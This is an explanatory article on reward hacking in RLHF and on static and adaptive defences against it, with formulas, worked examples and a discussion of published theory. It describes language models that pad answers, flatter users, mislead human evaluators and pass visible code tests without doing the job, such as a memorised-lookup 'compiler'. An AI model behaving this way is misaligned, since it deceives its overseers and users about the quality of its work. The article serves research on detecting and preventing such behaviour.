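# Static and adaptive defences against reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback

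## How learned rewards are trained, optimised and exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

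The method's best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the scores rise while the answers stay the same or get worse. Most defences are static, meaning that the developer fixes the rule or its weights before reinforcement learning starts and does not change them while it runs. A few are adaptive and change in response to the language model's behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, argue that static defences have no explicit means of detecting exploitation as it emerges. Whether they are right depends a good deal on where the score comes from and how it goes wrong.

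### From human comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of the pipeline, in which OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model could follow instructions passably.

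Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts from a further set of 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used the reward model's scores in place of human labels from the contractors.

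The link between a ranking and a number is a piece of statistics called the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. It ties the probability that a person prefers one response to another to the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, and $e$ is about 2.718. If one response scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so a person should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters.

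Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the other. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

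A reward score is therefore a fairly rough prediction of the choices of a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices with 72% accuracy and other contractors' choices with 70%. These accuracies are respectable, since the contractors themselves agreed only slightly more often, but they leave plenty of room for a reward model to be wrong in a consistent direction.

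### What the policy maximises

If the score were the only thing that counted, nothing would stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happened to score well. So developers subtract a charge for moving away from the starting point. In its usual form the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\, r(x,y) \,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

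$J(\pi)$ is the objective to be maximised. $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over prompts and then over the policy's responses to each prompt. $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the policy's probability distribution over responses to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the corresponding distribution for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. $\beta$ is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how heavily divergence from the reference model is penalised.

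The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the reference model would give an answer once in a thousand tries and the policy now gives it once in ten, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty on that answer is 0.46 points, so a score advantage of half a point outweighs it. Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty to "mitigate overoptimization", and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include one.

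Under the policy that maximises this objective, the probability of each response is exactly the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the score therefore have an exponential effect on the odds of a response. If the reward model overrates a padded answer by one point relative to a plain one, that mistake alone multiplies the optimal policy's odds of padding by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

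### Why optimisation exposes errors

The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained to raise. The true reward is how good a response is by the standard people care about, which cannot be observed during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two the proxy gap. They trace it to compression, because truthfulness, tone, safety and much else are combined into one number, so very different answers can earn the same score. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward flat or lower it. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. As Lambert points out, this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it was trained on. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores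 from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones.

Part of the gap between proxy and true reward arises because choosing the highest-scoring responses also favours those whose errors happened to raise their scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, and the true reward has three times the variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings an average of only three quarters of a point of true reward. This effect reduces the gain from optimising the proxy but never makes answers worse.

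Something else must make the answers worse, and Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a change in the answers themselves. The reward model learned from a fixed set of responses, which in InstructGPT's case came mostly from supervised models. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses unlike any in that set. Suppose the longer responses in the set were always better. A reward model could learn that longer is better and would look accurate on every test drawn from the same set. The rule would fail only at lengths the set didn't contain, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those lengths because they score highest.

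A reward model's accuracy on familiar responses is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently once the inputs changed. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on.

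Three exploits recur throughout the literature. Padding means lengthening answers without improving them, which raises the reward when the reward model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Sycophancy means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence, most of it observational, that links increases in sycophancy to preference data favouring agreeable answers. Gaming visible code tests means writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

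These behaviours do not all have the same cause. Padding can arise when a reward model generalises incorrectly from sound judgements, while flattery may arise because the model accurately learned what the judges liked. Code gaming doesn't require a learned reward model, because the visible tests are themselves the proxy.

### Telling hacking from improvement

Reward hacking and real improvement both raise the proxy reward on a developer's training chart. Telling them apart requires a second measure that the policy has not been trained against.

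In the laboratory, that measure is often the score from a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for human judges. Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a small model and measure its "true" reward with the large one at any point, without further human labelling. This set-up treats the gold model's score as the truth, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models tend to be correlated. An exploit that raises the scores of both the small model and the gold one counts as progress in the experiment.

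An external benchmark avoids that dependence on a related reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies trained on medical questions against HealthBench, a medical benchmark they had not used in training or in their own grading. Agreement from an independent source is persuasive, but a benchmark covers only what its makers include. A medical one will not detect that a policy has started to overpraise users' poetry, for example. A benchmark can also become a target for optimisation, and Wang and colleagues list overfitting to benchmarks among the forms of reward hacking.

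For code, researchers can hold back some of the tests. In SpecBench, the visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For example, a database program might pass separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then face a hidden query that does both. The written specification requires every such combination, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and treat the difference as the amount of reward hacking. But the difference can't be attributed to reward hacking alone, because honest mistakes in making features work together produce the same gap.

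*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with human review and found errors in both directions. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they ran slowly or missed an unusual case, while some shortcuts passed every held-out test because the tests sampled the possible inputs badly. A few attempts at cheating were so clumsy that they failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who looked only at passing programs would have missed them.

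Human judges come closest to the true reward, but they are slow and expensive, and a policy trained on human approval has already been optimised to win it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models that learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When this happens, human ratings can rise along with the proxy without any improvement in correctness.

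Model judges are cheaper, and they do well on clear cases. Gabor and colleagues rated them highly effective at spotting blatant cheating in code, though there were only twelve confirmed cases to find. One judge, GPT-5, also flagged a legitimate program because it contained an adjustable parameter. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies to check answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. They counted credit for a criterion as false only when all three judges rejected it, so their figures understate the problem, and they describe the panel as "not ground truth". A stronger judge cannot repair a poor rubric. When the rubric left out conciseness or some kinds of factual error, judges who followed it preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training.

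Beigi and colleagues group the defences developers use against reward hacking into three families, according to the part of the pipeline each changes. Regularisation restrains the optimisation, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. Reward-model improvement makes the score harder to exploit, for instance by averaging several reward models. Targeted debiasing removes the influence of a feature that developers already know the reward model overrates, such as length.

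## The argument that fixed defences miss new exploits

Beigi and colleagues object that developers settle all three kinds of defence before training begins, whereas exploits emerge during training. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, said that such methods "cannot detect or adapt to" exploits as they emerge. A revised version says only that these methods have no explicit means of detecting exploitation. That claim is much easier to defend, because it allows that fixed defences might block many unforeseen exploits without detecting them, while a single fixed defence that caught one would disprove the original claim.

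The argument bundles four claims together:

1. A fixed defence gives no signal that the policy is exploiting the reward.
2. It does not change once training starts.
3. Its designers must already know about an exploit to defend against it.
4. Novel exploits, meaning ones the designers had not identified, therefore get through.

Fixed defences give no signal of new exploits, which is a fair criticism of the defences but less so of the training runs that use them. A length penalty only lowers the scores of long answers, but developers can monitor other measurements during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several warning signs, including a reward score that climbs while the policy's win rate against the starting model stays flat, responses that keep getting longer, wording that becomes less varied, and a KL divergence above 15. Only the KL divergence is a by-product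 of a defence, and it measures how far the policy has moved but doesn't show whether it has improved.

Static defences by definition do not update, but some defences are hard to classify as static or adaptive. The same guide recommends a controller that targets a KL divergence of about 6 and raises $\beta$ automatically when the policy drifts further. The penalty then changes during training, but only in response to drift, so an exploit that requires little drift would not trigger an increase.

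The claim that fixed defences depend on prior knowledge of an exploit clearly holds for only one of the three families, targeted debiasing. For example, someone has to notice padding before anyone can write a length penalty. A KL penalty doesn't need this knowledge because it penalizes any drift from the reference model. Averaging several reward models doesn't require a list of exploits either.

The lack of a signal and of updates also does not imply that a fixed defence will miss new exploits. A door lock has no alarm and never changes, but it keeps out burglars the owner has never heard of. Whether a fixed defence stops a new exploit depends on what the defence does and on the exploit.

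### Three answers and three defences

A small example shows how this works. In symbols, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two match, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reads the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model supplies the prior belief and the reward supplies the evidence.

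Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a good answer 90% of the time, a padded one 8% of the time and a flattering one 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 1.0, 1.5 and 1.2, so it overrates both exploits, padding more than flattery. The table shows what the formula gives under different defences. Because of rounding, some rows do not sum to 100.

| Defence | $\beta$ | Good | Padded | Flattering |
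|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | – | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| KL penalty only | 0.1 | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| KL penalty, and 1.0 off the score for padding | 0.1 | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| KL penalty, and 1.0 off the score for padding | 0.05 | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| KL penalty, and an average of three reward models | 0.1 | 84% | 3% | 14% |
| Strong KL penalty only | 1.0 | 85% | 12% | 2% |

When a weak KL penalty is the only defence, padding comes to dominate. If a developer notices this and deducts a point for padding, it almost disappears, but flattery then rises to seven times its starting share. Halving $\beta$ makes flattery the most common answer.

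The incentive to flatter existed without the length penalty. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the policy gave about 16 flattering answers for every 100 good ones, with or without the penalty. Without it, padded answers displaced both kinds, and flattery fell to 1% of answers, half its starting share. A developer who inspected that run for behaviours to penalise would have had no reason to choose flattery.

The divergence figure would not have helped much either. It falls from about 2.06 to 0.23 when the developer adds the length penalty, because the policy shifts less towards padding. By that measure the second run looks much better, even though it contains about 12 times as much flattery.

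A stronger KL penalty holds both exploits near their starting shares without anyone having to identify them, but it restrains everything else equally. If the third answer were unusually helpful rather than flattering, with the same reference share and score, every figure in the table would stay the same, and the strong penalty would keep the helpful answer at 2%.

Now suppose the developer trains three reward models. They score padding 1.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and all three score the good answer 1.0 and flattery 1.2. The average for padding is 0.9, below the good answer, so averaging removes the incentive to pad even if nobody knew about it. Flattery still averages 1.2, and taking the lowest of the three scores would not help, because that is also 1.2. This defence depends on whether the reward models share the error, not on whether the designers foresaw it. Shared errors are one reason to doubt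 that better scoring alone will be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) consider it "hard, if not impossible" to stay free of exploits with reward models and combinations of them.

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, which real training may never reach, and a real prompt has an enormous number of possible answers. The percentages therefore illustrate what the incentives favour and are not forecasts.

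### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

The example assumes a reward model with two errors. A natural response is to look for a proxy whose errors do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

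$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards a policy earns under the two reward functions, for instance the proxy and the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises one average can never lower the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

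The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act randomly. A policy that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point on the proxy and 1 from the owner. Another policy, which always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 from the owner. The attic policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where training could nudge the action probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Average reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction,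 some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets contain open sets too.

A second, more hopeful theorem shows that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction, adding a condition that excludes sets whose policies differ along only a single line. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a reward model trained on human comparisons need not be one.

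The first theorem does not quite apply to language models, even though they choose their words by sampling from probabilities. The number of possible texts vastly exceeds the number of parameters in any network, so training cannot adjust every probability independently, and the policies it can reach may not contain an open set. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues have only a partial answer, with one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and another where it does not.

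They also describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy differs from the true reward only by underrating an excellent policy that training would never find. They give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy is also far from certain to cause hacking, since training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

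The theorem supports the view that no reward model is safe under unlimited optimisation. It is not a reason to prefer adaptive defences to fixed ones, because it also applies to a reward model retrained halfway through a run. In practice, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the set of possible policies, limiting the optimisation (for example, with a fixed KL penalty), or no longer relying on reward maximisation.

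Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the same complaint about strictness. They ask only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and they count as hacking only a fall in true reward below that policy's level. With this weaker definition, they prove a guarantee for policies that stay close to the start:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

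The two $\Delta$ terms are the changes in true and proxy reward since the start of training, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the starting policy. The correlation between the two rewards is $\rho$, which must be positive. $\chi^2$ measures drift and rises much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours responses the starting policy rarely gave.

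Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound falls to minus a quarter, so the true reward may have dropped.

The bound does not depend on knowing what the exploits are, which counts heavily against the idea that fixed defences must miss new ones, at least while drift stays small. However, a developer needs some measure of the true reward to estimate the correlation, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that the usual KL-penalised objective lacks the same guarantee. The bound also covers only the average across answers, so a new exploit could still appear in some of them if others improved enough to compensate.

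### What changes when the goal can change

The strongest theoretical case for updating comes from a different model, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

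If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that starts there and maximises its proxy ends with about 7.1 on each of the rewarded attributes and zero on the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute its goal omits ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any chosen level, whichever attributes the goal includes. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, since each further gain in revenue is worth less and is harder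 to obtain.

The person can then replace the goal at regular intervals, but this alone achieves nothing in the worst case. A robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the person next replaces the goal, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Updating begins to help when the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise a rewarded one. The person should then reward the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource, which in the recommendation example are the scarcest ones. Close enough to the current state, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. The person lets the robot improve things a little, checks again and picks a new set. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks, improvement continues until the most valuable omitted attribute is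 worth as much as the least valuable rewarded one.

The same paper also describes a fixed defence that works. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, and its goal reflects how the person values the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the person, even if the goal is never updated. This rule is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed. A KL penalty is similar but cruder, since it discourages changes of every kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the best result by holding the omitted attributes still and also updating the goal regularly, which makes the process converge on the best possible state.

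Several of these assumptions fit language models poorly. The robot's goal leaves out some things the person values, but rewards nothing the person doesn't value. Reward models also reward things that are worth nothing to the reader, such as extra length. The robot optimises without limit, while developers restrain and stop RLHF runs. The argument also requires that omitted attributes can fall very far, but there may be a limit to how bad one answer to a tax question can be.

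The assumptions about the person matter even more for the case against fixed defences. At every check, the person sees the full state of the world and knows which attributes matter most. In RLHF, that would mean observing the true reward, which developers cannot do. The model therefore shows that updates help somebody who can already tell what has gone wrong. Beigi and colleagues' proposed detector, which is trained against a model that looks for exploits, is an attempt to supply that ability.

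Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the argument about omitted attributes closer to language models. They treat a model as dividing a limited budget of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the evaluation measures. The model gives weight $\lambda$ to the evaluation and $1-\lambda$ to what people really want. A measured quality $i$, with true importance $w_i$ and evaluation weight $r_i$, has an effective weight of $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$, while an unmeasured one has only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never receive more effort than they ideally would. This matches the "whack-a-mole" pattern they see in practice, where developers patch one exploit and the model starts gaming something else that is unmonitored.

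The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one, so it does not show that training makes answers worse than they were before. It also applies to any evaluation that leaves something out, including a recently updated one. An update can shift effort towards a neglected quality, but some distortion remains as long as the evaluation is incomplete.

Weaker guarantees may be possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that feedback can repair a proxy enough that the best policy under it earns at least as much true reward as the reference model. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but not as Skalse and colleagues do.

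Updates can also preserve an error. Wang and colleagues argue that static benchmarks and one-off patches are not enough, but they warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. In the three-answer example, if the people who labelled the policy's new answers liked flattery as much as the original labellers did, the retrained reward model would still score the flattering answer 1.2.

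## Penalising drift from the starting model

The usefulness of a KL penalty depends on how far a policy can drift from the starting model before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains, and on whether the penalty does more than stopping training early would.

### How far a policy can drift

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2022. Their models are small by today's standards, but later work still builds on the curves they found. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The labels contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred.

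Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. The selected answers differ from the policy's usual ones by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and they used a KL penalty with it in only one set of experiments.

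One riddle from the best-of-n runs was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers and an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

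Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward follows smooth curves. Gao and colleagues wrote them in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to each set of runs and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the reward climbs at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trial and error, and it cannot hold for very small drifts, where its slope becomes infinite.

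The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With the illustrative values $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 and a gold reward of 0.90. The gold reward falls to 0.39 at a KL of 100, and beyond a KL of about 148 the policy is worse than the model it started from.

Larger proxies had almost the same $a$ but a smaller $b$. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.175 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 41 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.12. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

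These distances are not comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result, so a KL of 10 can be a lot of optimisation for best-of-n and very little for reinforcement learning. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

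### What the penalty added

The exception was an experiment in which Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. A larger penalty only made the policy settle sooner and closer to its starting point, much like stopping the run early. The proxy reward at a given KL was higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. In the worked example, a penalty could hold the policy at a KL of 20 instead of letting it reach 100, but it could not raise the gold reward above 0.90.

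They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, so even the runs without a penalty had some restraint on drift.

Stopping early still helps considerably. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a policy rewarded for positive sentiment without a KL penalty continued a love story with phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When Ouyang and colleagues tried different penalties on InstructGPT, human ratings were poor with coefficients of 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This fits the early-stopping account, in which a policy with no penalty goes past the peak and a large penalty keeps it from getting there.

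Ouyang and colleagues needed human ratings to find that range. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a way to choose a limit from the amount of preference data instead. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the policy can learn about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons. With a KL limit of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

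$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, and drifting further than that brings no extra benefit. Ten times as much data would raise the useful limit only to 11.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish very quickly. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning, so the limit is only a starting point for a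 real training run.

### When a small drift is enough

A limit on KL is only protective if harmful policies lie far from the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that they can lie arbitrarily close to it when the reward model's error has a heavy tail. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A heavy tail means that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Extreme errors are then still rare, but common enough for a policy to exploit them while staying close to the reference model.

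If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. One such policy gives a total probability of $c/t$ to the answers that score above $t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the inverse of those answers' probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ increases with $c$ fixed.

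Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so it scores above 1,000 in one answer in a billion. A policy that does so in 0.5% of its answers gains about 7.5 points of average reward for a KL of 0.07. A policy that scores above a million in five answers per million gains the same amount for a KL of 0.00014. If the reference model instead had a light tail, with a chance of $e^{-t}$, either policy would have a KL of about 5.

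None of this necessarily improves the answers. If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in its average, so almost all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A KL penalty works much better when the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, so the policy favours good answers as strongly as it would if the reward model made no errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if the true reward has no upper bound, it grows without limit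 as the penalty weakens.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The score distributions looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worrying, since using the best of them in 1% of answers would have produced a KL of about 13 and a gain of less than 0.03 points. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

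Of the two assumptions, light tails and independent errors, independence is less likely to hold. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which should not happen if both assumptions are true. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors and true reward are related. For example, if a reward model makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on excellent or terrible ones, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre answers that it overrates, even if its errors average zero. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

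### A steeper charge for unusual answers

Laidlaw and colleagues defend penalising drift but think developers are wrong to measure it with KL divergence. Their lower bound on true reward instead uses the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it increases very little when an answer goes from almost impossible to merely rare.

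In the heavy-tailed example, the policy made some answers five million times as likely. Its KL divergence was only 0.07, but its $\chi^2$ divergence was about 25,000. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound leads to a penalty of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and $\rho$ is its correlation with the true reward, both measured on the starting policy's answers. At a correlation of 0.8, the penalty would be about 95 standard deviations and the gain about nine, so this penalty would far outweigh the gain, whereas the KL penalty did not.

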